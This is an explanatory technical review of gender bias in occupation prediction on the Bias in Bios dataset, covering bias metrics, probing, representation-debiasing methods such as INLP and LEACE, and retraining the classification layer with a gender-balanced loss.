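# Reducing gender bias in occupation prediction by retraining the classification layer on balanced data

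## Occupation prediction, the two parts of the model, and how bias is measured

Occupation prediction is a text classification task in which a model takes a short biography and predicts the person's occupation. These models often have different accuracy for women and men in the same occupation. For instance, a female surgeon may be less likely than a male surgeon to be labeled "surgeon". The task has been a standard test for research on gender bias in language models since 2019, partly because it resembles something recruiters do.

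Many models for the task have two parts. An encoder, usually a pretrained language model, turns the text into a vector of numbers called the representation. A classification layer then turns that vector into a probability for each occupation. When the errors differ between women and men, the fault may lie in the encoder, the classification layer or both, and researchers have argued for each view. The answer matters in practice because a classification layer is small and takes little compute to retrain, for example on data in which women and men count equally within each occupation, whereas an encoder is large and may serve many applications at once. Most of the core experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and use encoders from the same generation as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. These encoders are small by 2026 standards, but the dataset and the measures remain in use.

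### The Bias in Bios dataset

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the data for *Bias in Bios*. They searched sixteen releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with two capitalised words, as in a name, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's classification of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged variants such as "economics professor" into "professor", and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 English biographies with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). The smallest group is rappers, with 1,406 biographies, while professors have 118,400. Later copies are slightly smaller because some pages have disappeared from the web. LabHC's copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face has about 396,000 biographies, of which 46.1% describe women.

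The first sentence of each biography names the occupation, so it provides the correct label and is removed from the text given to the classifier. If a biography begins by calling Nancy Lee a registered nurse, the classifier must predict "nurse" from the later sentences about her degree and her experience in patient support.

The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies. People usually write such biographies in the third person, about themselves or someone they know, so De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the pronoun as a likely self-identification. The label is either female or male, and they acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, call the binary label a major limitation of their own work on the same data. Every gap in this literature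 is a difference between two groups, so a model could fail badly on nonbinary people without any change in the published figures.

The task was chosen for its link to recruiting. Recruiters often browse candidates' websites to learn their current occupations, and software could do this for very large numbers of people. If the software misses a larger share of the women in an occupation than of the men, some qualified women are excluded before anyone has looked at them.

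### Encoder and classification layer

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe a classification network as an encoder followed by one linear layer. With a bias term and the usual conversion to probabilities, the model for a text x is

h = enc(x)

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the representation. The matrix W has one row of weights for each occupation, and b has one number for each. To score an occupation, the layer multiplies the entries of h by the weights in that occupation's row, adds them up and adds the number from b. The softmax function turns the scores s into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

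p(y) = exp(s(y)) / Σ exp(s(k)), with the sum over all occupations k

The model predicts the occupation with the highest probability. In their main experiments, Orgad and colleagues use the base version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 120 million weights, as the encoder. It produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a linear layer for 28 occupations has 28 × 768 + 28 = 21,532 weights.

There are two common ways to train such a model. Fine-tuning trains the encoder and the classification layer together, so the representations change as the model learns the task. The other way is to freeze the encoder, compute all the vectors once and train only W and b. Orgad and colleagues did both. Without any attempt to reduce bias, the fine-tuned model reached 86.1% accuracy and the linear layer on frozen RoBERTa reached 82.4%. The frozen set-up is less accurate but useful for locating bias, because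 the representations stay the same and any change in the errors must come from the classification layer.

### The TPR gap

The true positive rate (TPR) of an occupation is the share of its members whom the model classifies correctly. The usual measure of bias compares this rate for women and men:

TPR gap = (share of the occupation's women classified correctly) − (share of its men classified correctly)

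A negative gap means that the model correctly classifies a smaller share of the women in an occupation than of the men. For example, a simple "bag of words" classifier, which records only which words occur in a biography, correctly classified 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male surgeons in the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues. This is a TPR gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in that data.

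Suppose a recruiter runs this classifier on 1,000 surgeons with the same mix, 146 women and 854 men. It correctly identifies about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Women make up 11.6% of the surgeons it identifies, compared with 14.6% of the original group. If the true positive rates were equal, the share would have stayed at 14.6%, however many surgeons the classifier missed overall.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove the general rule that the ratio of women to men among the correctly classified equals their ratio in the occupation multiplied by the ratio of their true positive rates. For surgeons, the ratio of true positive rates is 54.5/71, or about 0.77. Whenever the minority gender in an occupation also has the lower rate, its share shrinks, which they call compounding an imbalance. They also simulated ten rounds of this, with the people correctly classified in one round forming the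 candidate pool for the next, and the minority's share kept falling. The simulation is more an illustration than a forecast, because it assumes that the gap in true positive rates keeps tracking the gender mix as it did in the original data.

### From 28 gaps to one number

Researchers have summarized the 28 gaps in a single figure in different ways. Orgad and colleagues add up the absolute values. Their fine-tuned model without debiasing has a sum of 2.39, an average of about 8.5 points per occupation. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, introduced the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, which they most wanted to reduce. The third summary is the Pearson correlation between an occupation's gap and the percentage of women in it. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means the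 model does relatively better on women in occupations where women are common and relatively worse where they are rare. The correlation does not measure the size of the gaps.

An invented example with four occupations shows how far these can diverge. The women's shares in the four are 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%.

| Classifier | TPR gaps in the four occupations | Sum of absolute gaps | RMS gap | Correlation with share of women |
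|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04, −0.01, +0.01, +0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| B | +0.10, −0.10, −0.10, +0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| C | 0, −0.30, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

B is the worst of the three by the sum, C by the RMS and A by the correlation. A treats women and men almost alike, but its small errors all follow the existing imbalance. B makes sizeable errors unrelated to that imbalance, and C performs badly for women in a single occupation. The measures can also conflict on real models. When Orgad and colleagues compared two ways of balancing the training data on a frozen encoder, one gave a slightly lower sum and the other a much lower correlation. A claim that a method "reduces bias" should therefore name the measure.

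All of these summaries give every occupation the same weight, so rappers, who make up 0.35% of the biographies, count as much as professors, who make up nearly 30%. A gap estimated from only a few people can therefore change the total.

The TPR gap also measures only one kind of error. It is based on a condition from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt and colleagues, 2016), that the true positive rate should be the same in each group. Three broader criteria compare whole distributions. Independence holds when women and men receive each predicted occupation at the same rate. Separation holds when, among people with the same true occupation, the predictions have the same distribution for women and men, so it covers false positive rates as well as true positive rates. Sufficiency holds when, among people who receive the same prediction, the true occupations have the same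 distribution for women and men. Orgad and colleagues measure violations of these criteria by adding up the distances between each gender's distribution and the distribution for everyone.

A classifier can also satisfy some of these criteria and violate others. A perfect classifier would satisfy separation and sufficiency on Bias in Bios but violate independence, because the women and men in the data hold different occupations. A useless classifier can satisfy independence but violate the other two. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses an independence measure to compare 16 open language models on 30,000 of the biographies. One of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, has a fairly low distance of 13.3% between its predictions for women and for men, but an accuracy of only 28.7%. Labelling everyone a professor would give a distance of zero and an accuracy of 30%.

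### The 2019 results, and what scrubbing leaves behind

The pattern among surgeons was typical of the other occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested three classifiers: the bag of words, a model that averages ready-made word vectors, and a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in order. The correlation between the TPR gap and the percentage of women was 0.85, 0.86 and 0.82 respectively. Both women and men tended to have lower TPRs in occupations where they were the minority.

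To see how much of this came from explicit gender words, they removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the remaining gender words, such as "she" for "he". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag of words, 12.2% with the averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. Some changes follow familiar stereotypes. Among the female rappers whom the bag-of-words classifier got right only after the swap, 14.7% had previously been classified as models.

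One remedy, called scrubbing, is to delete these words before training. It removes the person's first name, pronouns such as "she" and "his", and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms. Orgad and colleagues also delete words such as "husband" and "wife". In the 2019 experiments, scrubbing barely reduced accuracy and made the gaps smaller, but it did not remove them. The correlations fell only to 0.74 for the bag of words, 0.71 for the word vectors and 0.74 for the neural network, and some occupations still had very large gaps.

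The reason is that many parts of a biography correlate with gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text, using a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations so that occupation could not help the prediction. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network relied most on words like "women", "husband" and "mother", but many other words correlate weakly with gender, and deleting them all would not be feasible. These correlations may arise because women and men present themselves differently, or because they specialise in different parts of the same occupation. The data cannot separate these explanations, which call for different responses because a person's specialism is more relevant to a recruiter than their phrasing.

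The gaps between women and men persisted with stronger encoders. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen BERT vectors and found an RMS gap of 0.184 and a correlation of 0.883 between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation, at 80.9% accuracy. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (February 2026) reported an RMS gap of 28.5 points for Llama-3.1, a language model from Meta, on a reduced version of the dataset. The model's overall accuracy was 76.4% for women and 69.2% for men, so comparing only the totals would suggest a modest advantage for women and hide much larger differences within occupations. Part of the 28.5 points may be noise, because a reduced dataset contains few women or few men in some occupations. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), on language models trained on synthetic text, also uses the RMS of the gaps, but its models only choose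 between two occupations at a time. A language model that answers in words has no separate layer trained on the 28 occupations, so such results show that a gap exists but give little evidence about which part of a classifier produces it.

### Probes and compression

The 2019 gender classifiers took the text as input. Locating bias in the encoder requires running the same test on its representations, using a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained on frozen representations to predict some property, in this case gender. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain gender information.

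The simplest score for a probe is its accuracy, sometimes called "leakage". Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, showed that accuracy can be misleading. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the lowest layer of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained it again on tags that earlier researchers had assigned to words at random. Random tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them, yet it scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones.

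Their solution is to measure both the probe's final performance and the effort it needs to get there. Applied to gender, the method imagines a sender and a receiver who both have the representations. Only the sender knows the gender labels, and it has to transmit them in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at one bit each. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. This is about 0.15 bits if the probe gave the correct gender a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gave it only 0.1. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far before each new block, until all the labels have been sent. When gender is easy to read from the vectors, the probe learns it from the first few blocks and the remaining labels need very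 few bits. In the test with ELMo, this method gave the right ranking, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, express the result as a ratio, the compression:

compression = (bits needed without a probe) / (bits needed with the probe)

For n biographies and two genders, the numerator is n bits. A compression of 1 means the representations did not help the probe predict gender, and higher values mean gender is easier to extract. Orgad and colleagues use this ratio, with a linear probe, to measure gender extractability. For RoBERTa before any training on occupations, it was 10.1, so encoding the gender labels with the probe took about n/10 bits.

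High compression shows that gender information is available to the classification layer, but not whether the layer uses it or whether using it leads to unequal errors. For example, the neural network of De-Arteaga and colleagues gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations where its TPR gap was close to zero.

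## The position that the bias lies in the encoder

The classification layer's only input is the encoder's representation, so if a classifier makes different errors for women and men in the same occupation, their representations must differ. Researchers who place the fault in the encoder therefore try to produce representations without gender information. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) state that a model can be fair if its representations do not encode demographic information.

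### The argument from gender-free representations

The argument has two premises:

1. The classification layer receives only the representation h. It never sees the biography or the gender label.
2. If h is statistically independent of gender, then so is anything computed from h.

The predicted occupation is therefore independent of gender. The first premise is true by construction. The second is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about something else. Belrose and colleagues rely on the same theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from representations.

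The conclusion holds for every possible classification layer, including a nonlinear one or one trained on badly unbalanced data. This is the position's main attraction, because a company could clean one encoder and reuse it in many applications without checking each new classification layer for gender bias.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, put the argument in this form for text classifiers. They call a protected attribute "guarded" if no classifier can predict it from the representation better than chance, and "leaked" otherwise. In an appendix they state three lemmas about a model whose representation guards the attribute:

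- It satisfies demographic parity, another name for the independence criterion.
- It satisfies equality of odds, another name for the separation criterion.
- It satisfies equality of opportunity, meaning that the true positive rates are equal.

The lemmas assume two task labels and two groups, each making up half of the data. The proof about equality of odds also assumes that both groups have the same mix of labels. Bias in Bios meets none of these conditions.

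Even in the special setup, only the lemma about demographic parity holds. The proof of the other two relies on the false inference that if both groups receive a label equally often overall, they must also receive it equally often within each true class. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are nurses and the rest are surgeons. A classifier labels 90% of the female nurses and 10% of the female surgeons "nurse". For men, the figures are 60% and 40%. Half of each gender receives the label "nurse", so the label carries no information about gender. Yet in both occupations the classifier is right about 90% of the women and 60% of the men, a TPR gap of 30 points.

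### Independence overall and within occupations

The argument can be repaired by asking for a different kind of independence. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, distinguish the two kinds:

| Condition on the representation | In symbols | What follows for the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of gender overall | P(h given gender) = P(h) | Women and men receive each predicted occupation at the same rate |
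| Independent of gender within each occupation | P(h given gender and occupation) = P(h given occupation) | Women and men in the same occupation have the same true positive rate |

The second result holds because a classification layer divides the space of possible vectors into regions, one for each occupation. If the vectors of female and male surgeons have the same distribution, the same share of each group falls in the "surgeon" region wherever the boundaries are, so the TPR gap is zero.

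Vectors that are independent of gender within each occupation can still contain information about gender. In Bias in Bios, 85% of surgeons are men, so a vector that identifies a person as a surgeon also indicates that the person is probably a man. Removing this information too would require the vectors to be independent of gender overall, which destroys information about occupations.

To see why, suppose that 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Independence overall requires the model to predict "nurse" for the same share q of each gender. The error rate is then at least the distance between q and 80% for women, and between q and 20% for men. For any q, the two error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points, even if every biography makes the occupation obvious. Petersen and colleagues cite a general proof of this bound by Zhao and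 Gordon, and give their own example of breast cancer, which a useful classifier should not diagnose equally often in women and men.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows roughly how much occupation accuracy is lost when gender information is removed from representations of Bias in Bios. The method compresses the representations to fewer dimensions while making the distributions for women and men more alike. With 200 dimensions, stronger matching reduced the accuracy of a gender probe from 64.1% to 56.8%, while occupation accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 68.5%. The most severe setting kept 50 dimensions and reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.0%, about the same as guessing "male" every time, but occupation accuracy fell to 54.2%. Some of this loss comes from having fewer dimensions, but most of the gender information could be removed with little loss of occupation accuracy, and removing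 the rest lowered it much more.

To avoid this damage, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose SPLICE, a method that removes the linear relation between the representation and gender while preserving the linear relation between the representation and occupation. They also prove that if a developer retrains the classification layer without regularization (a penalty on large weights), all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions. This limits what SPLICE can achieve, because in that case the choice of directions to remove alone determines how much occupation information is lost.

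### Adversarial training

There are two main families of removal methods. Adversarial training changes the encoder itself, by training it against a second network, the adversary, that tries to predict the protected attribute from h. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into representations.
2. The classification layer predicts the task label from them, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute.
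3. The classification layer and the adversary each adjust their weights to reduce their own errors.
4. The encoder adjusts its weights to reduce the errors of the classification layer and increase those of the adversary.

If L(task) and L(adv) are the losses of the two predictors, the encoder minimises

L(task) − λ · L(adv)

where λ sets how much weight the encoder gives to defeating the adversary. In practice, programmers place a "gradient reversal layer" between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the training signal by −λ on the way back, so that the encoder learns the opposite of what would help the adversary.

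Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets. In one experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet expressed positive or negative sentiment, and the protected attribute was the author's race, inferred from location and language. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary seemed to have failed completely, with 49.0% accuracy where chance was 50%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design, the "attacker", on its representations. The attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

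They found the same pattern for gender in models trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. An attacker recovered gender with 60.1% accuracy from an ordinary encoder and 58.5% from an adversarially trained one, while task accuracy fell from 77.5% to 75.6%. The ordinary encoder was trained on data balanced for both gender and the task label, so balanced data alone did not keep gender out of the representations.

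Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and groups of adversaries reduced the leakage in some cases, but none removed it. With ten adversaries, the model could no longer learn the main task. Attackers also succeeded on the data used for the adversarial training, so overfitting did not explain the leakage. A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against its current adversary, and can store the information in a form which that adversary has not learned to detect. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on adversarial training to achieve fairness.

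### Iterative nullspace projection

The other family leaves the encoder's weights alone and edits the vectors it produces. The best-known method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*. It works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations. Its weights form a vector w, which points in the direction that best separates women from men.
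2. Remove that direction from every representation. If w has length one, the new vector is h′ = h − (h·w)w.
3. Train a new gender classifier on the new vectors. It will usually find another direction that still reveals gender, so remove that one too.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier predicts gender better than always guessing the more common one.
5. Train a new classification layer for occupations on the final vectors.

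For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w = 2 and the new vector is (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is zero, so the gender classifier would now give this person the same score as everyone else. Together, the removals are equivalent to multiplying h by a single matrix P.

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that gender could be unpredictable in the dataset as a whole but still predictable within a single occupation, such as nursing. They therefore trained each gender classifier for Bias in Bios on the biographies of one randomly chosen occupation. This moves the method towards making the representations independent of gender within each occupation, which equal true positive rates require.

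They used 300 rounds for BERT. Each round can remove one dimension, so BERT's vectors may lose as many as 300 of their 768 dimensions. According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), which proposes a nonlinear alternative, every projection also shortens the vectors, and enough projections would reduce them to zero.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, argue that so many rounds are unnecessary. Their method, mean projection, averages the vectors for women and for men separately, then removes the direction between the two averages. On a set of word vectors, a single mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. On Bias in Bios, they computed one such direction for each of the 28 occupations.

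Both papers report results for a linear classification layer on frozen BERT:

| Experiment | Accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Null It Out*, before | 80.9% | 0.184 | 0.883 |
| *Null It Out*, after INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 | 0.470 |
| Haghighatkhah and colleagues, before | 74.7% | 0.153 | 0.852 |
| Haghighatkhah and colleagues, after INLP | 74.7% | 0.065 | 0.353 |
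| Haghighatkhah and colleagues, after mean projection | 75.2% | 0.087 | 0.395 |

The 74.7% accuracy before debiasing is doubtful. It is identical to the figure after INLP and six points below the figure in *Null It Out* for nearly the same experiment, so it may be a copying error. If it were correct, removing gender information would not reduce accuracy, whereas *Null It Out* reports a loss of 5.7 points. The paper by Haghighatkhah and colleagues also gives 0.083 instead of 0.087 for mean projection in its summary table. Its text reports that INLP reduced the gap by 64.3% and mean projection by 52.2%, but these percentages are relative to the bag-of-words gap of 0.182. Relative to BERT's gap of 0.153, the reductions are 58% and 43%.

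These results are the best evidence for the encoder position. The classification layers before and after removal were trained on the same unbalanced biographies, yet the gap fell by roughly half when the vectors contained less gender information. INLP also did better than scrubbing. With averaged word vectors, it reduced the correlation between the gaps and the share of women to 0.425 while leaving words such as "she" and "his" in the biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted such words and reached 0.71.

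More recent results are mixed. Belrose and colleagues derived LEACE, a formula that removes all linearly available gender information in one step while changing the vectors as little as possible. It reduced the gap for BERT from 0.198 to 0.084. When Holsteg and colleagues later applied LEACE to all 28 occupations and retrained the last layer, the gap fell only from 14.24 to 13.13 points. The benefit evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

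None of these methods reduced the gap to zero. One reason is that they guarantee less than the argument requires. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at predicting gender, as measured by the usual training losses, if and only if the average vector is the same for women and men. Equal averages are a much weaker condition than independence between the vector and gender. Suppose three women each score 1 for "surgeon", three men score 3, 0 and 0, and the model predicts "surgeon" for any score above 2. Both groups average 1, but the model predicts "surgeon" for one man and no women.

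Nonlinear classifiers can find still more gender information. Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. A linear classifier had separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after INLP. A small neural network still reached 85.0% after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) ask users of *nullspace projection*, the public code for INLP, not to treat the resulting vectors as gender-neutral.

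### Debiased vectors that still reveal gender

The same problem had already appeared with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two debiased sets of embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues made the first in 2016 by removing the direction from "she" to "he" from the existing vectors of all words that are not gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues trained the second in 2018 to concentrate most gender information in the last number of each vector, which users could then discard.

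Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest male association in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female association. They used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased vectors for these words into two clusters, without giving it any information about gender. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words in the 2016 set and 85.6% in the 2018 set. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with strong gender associations and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the association correctly for 88.88% of the words in the 2016 set and 96.53% in the 2018 set. Before debiasing, its accuracy was above 98% on both sets.

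This is because debiasing left most distances between words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A hiring model could learn to score one such group of words higher than another without using any explicitly gendered word.

This finding shows how hard it is to remove gender from representations, but it does not refute the argument from gender-free representations, because the vectors were never free of gender information. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose a gender direction in advance, and gender turned out to be spread over many others. INLP was partly a response to this. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten directions that INLP had learned from the data, a linear classifier could identify a word's gender association only 54.4% of the time. When they instead removed ten hand-picked directions, such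 as the one from "man" to "woman", the classifier was still right 80.7% of the time. But even when one kind of classifier cannot detect gender, a stronger one may succeed.

### When debiasing makes the classifier worse

Removing gender information incompletely can even increase the bias. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a recurrent neural network on Bias in Bios with GloVe vectors as its fixed input. They compared the original vectors, the original vectors with scrubbed biographies, vectors debiased with the 2016 method, and vectors debiased with a stricter version of that method, which they called strong debiasing. They then froze each trained model and trained a probe to predict gender from its last layer before the occupation scores.

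| Input | Occupation accuracy | Mean absolute TPR gap | Accuracy of gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Scrubbed biographies | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Debiased vectors | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strongly debiased vectors | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

The standard method increased the average gap by about 30%. Prost and colleagues traced this to gendered words such as "he", "she" and "mother". The method removes the gender direction from neutral words but keeps it in gendered ones, because word vectors should represent what those words mean. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors many of them have a slight male or female association. When the researchers averaged the vectors over a whole biography, this noise nearly hid the clear signal from the few gendered words, and the averages for women's and men's biographies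 overlapped heavily. Debiasing removed the noise but kept the signal, which made the person's gender easier for the network to detect.

Strong debiasing removes the gender direction from every word, including "he" and "she". It also gives both words in each gendered pair the same vector, so the network cannot distinguish "he" from "she" but can still detect that the sentence contains a pronoun. This is probably why it reduced accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.4 for scrubbing, which deletes words from the sentences. Both steps were necessary for the full effect. Merging the pairs without removing the gender direction gave a gap of 0.080, and removing the direction without merging the pairs gave 0.103, which is worse than with no debiasing.

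A defender of the encoder position can accept these findings. The debiased vectors made gender easier to extract from the trained network and the gap grew, while the strongly debiased vectors had the opposite effect on both. Four models are too few to establish a general relation between how easily gender can be extracted and the size of the gap, but the results fit the argument. They count against assuming that debiasing one component, here the input vectors, will make the whole model fairer.

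### Sufficient but not necessary

The argument's premises show that a representation without gender information within each occupation is sufficient for equal true positive rates, but not that it is necessary, because a classification layer can ignore part of its input. Better methods for removing gender information cannot fix this gap in the argument.

Suppose gender lies along a single direction w, and every occupation's row of weights in the matrix W is at right angles to w. A probe would easily recover gender from the encoder's vectors, but moving a vector along w would not change any occupation's score. Biased predictions from a representation that contains gender therefore do not prove that the encoder has to change, because different weights in the classification layer might correct them.

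INLP itself illustrates this. Its final model multiplies the representation by the projection matrix P and then by the new classification weights W′. Matrix multiplication allows the brackets to move:

W′(Ph) = (W′P)h

The left side describes a classification layer applied to cleaned vectors, and the right side describes a different linear layer, with weights W′P, applied to the original BERT vectors, which retain all their gender information. The two models give each biography the same scores. A linear layer on an unchanged encoder could therefore have achieved whatever INLP achieved by removing gender from the representations.

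## The position that the classification layer turns gender information into bias

According to this second position, gender information in a representation does no harm until the classification layer gives it weight, which the layer learns to do from unbalanced training data. INLP edits the vectors before classification, but its final model gives the same scores as a different linear layer applied to the original vectors. A layer can therefore treat women and men more equally even when their gender can still be predicted from its input. Among researchers who use Bias in Bios, Orgad and colleagues come closest to this position. They conclude from an experiment with unchanged RoBERTa vectors that a single linear layer can remove much of the bias if it is trained on balanced data, although they also blame the encoder.

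### Containing gender and using it

A probe shows whether a representation contains gender information. A classification layer uses that information if changing it alone changes the relative scores of the occupations.

For a linear layer, the difference is easy to state. Let u be the direction along which gender varies, and let w(surgeon) and w(nurse) be two rows of the weight matrix W. Moving a vector one unit along u changes the surgeon score relative to the nurse score by

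(w(surgeon) − w(nurse)) · u

The layer ignores gender if the rows of its weight matrix all have the same dot product with u, the gender direction. Gender then raises or lowers every occupation's score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. Rows at right angles to u meet this condition because their products are all zero, but any other shared value works too.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, found a similar difference in four open language models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. They took 270 biographies from each of the 28 occupations, half of them about women, and removed names and pronouns. They then inserted each of 470 first names and asked the models for the person's occupation. Only the name varied, so any change in the answer came from the name. With more feminine names, Llama-3.1-8B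 recognised dietitians more often (a correlation of 0.68) and pastors less often (−0.55). Women make up 93% of the dietitians in the dataset and 24% of the pastors. The model classified one dietitian, whose biography mentions "becoming a new mom", as a personal trainer under the names Duc and Hunter and as a dietitian under Laquinta and Bonnie.

An and colleagues also measured how feminine each name was in the model's internal vectors, and how closely this tracked the probability of the correct occupation. Across occupations, this internal measure correlated with the bias in the answers at 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. But it did not reflect the bias for nurses and journalists, and it indicated a bias for physicians and accountants that the answers did not show. The vectors for the names contained gender information throughout, so its presence alone did not determine which occupations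 showed a bias. These models answer in words, so this experiment is not evidence that a classification layer causes the bias. First names also differ in ways other than gender, such as how common they are.

### Why unbalanced data gives gender a weight

Let y be the occupation, g the person's gender, and s the task evidence, meaning everything else in the representation that helps to identify the occupation. Bayes' rule gives

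p(y|s,g) = p(y) · p(g|y) · p(s|y,g) / p(s,g)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y|s,g) = log p(y) + log p(g|y) + log p(s|y,g) + constant

The constant, −log p(s,g), is the same for every occupation, so it cannot affect which one is predicted. The base-rate term, log p(y), is higher for common occupations. The gender term, log p(g|y), is higher for occupations in which many of the people have this person's gender. The evidence term, log p(s|y,g), is higher for occupations in which people of this gender tend to have biographies like this one.

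A layer that minimises the usual training loss approximates the left side of the equation, so it has to learn the gender term along with the other two. It does this even if the biographies of women and men in the same occupation are identical apart from the pronouns. Gender helps to predict occupation in data where most surgeons are men, so learning the gender term is not a training error.

The size of the effect depends on which occupations the model is choosing between. According to *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023), women make up 15% of the surgeons in the Bias in Bios training data and 49.5% of the physicians. The gender term therefore adds log(0.15/0.495) = −1.19 to the log-odds of surgeon over physician for a woman, and log(0.85/0.505) = +0.52 for a man. If both occupations were equally common, the model would classify a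 woman as a surgeon only if the rest of her biography were at least 3.3 times as likely for a surgeon as for a physician, compared with 0.6 times for a man.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that their classifiers used gender to separate similar occupations with different gender mixes, such as physicians and surgeons. The errors that disappeared when they swapped the gender words fit this explanation. Of the female surgeons whom the bag-of-words classifier got right only after the swap, it had originally classified 3.8% as physicians and 4.8% as professors. Of the male paralegals it got right only after the swap, it had classified 7.1% as attorneys, and of the male interior designers, 4.7% as architects.

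### The gender-balanced loss

The derivation also suggests a remedy. If women and men count equally within each occupation, p(g|y) is one half everywhere. The gender term is then log ½ for every occupation and cancels. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, propose a loss that does this:

L = Σ (n(y)/n) · ½ · [L(y, women) + L(y, men)], with the sum over all occupations y

Here n is the number of biographies, n(y) is the number in occupation y, and L(y, women) is the average loss over the women in that occupation. This is the same as giving each biography the weight

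n(y) / (2 · n(y,g))

where n(y,g) is the number of people in the occupation with that person's gender. If 15% of surgeons are women, each female surgeon gets a weight of 3.33 and each male surgeon 0.59. Each gender then carries half of the occupation's total weight, and the total stays the same.

Han and colleagues present the loss as a stand-in for equal true positive rates. The average loss for female surgeons is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to "surgeon", so lowering it tends to raise their true positive rate. The loss stops the larger group from outweighing the smaller one, but it doesn't penalize a difference between women and men, so a gap can remain if one group's biographies are harder to classify.

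Subsampling also makes p(g|y) one half, but it can change the base-rate term. Suppose a developer discards men from both occupations until the numbers of men and women are equal. This leaves 30% of the surgeons and 99% of the physicians, which lowers the score for "surgeon" relative to "physician" by 1.19 for everyone. Between these two occupations, subsampling removes the effect of gender by giving men the disadvantage that women already had in the original data, whereas reweighting moves both groups to a common level between their original ones.

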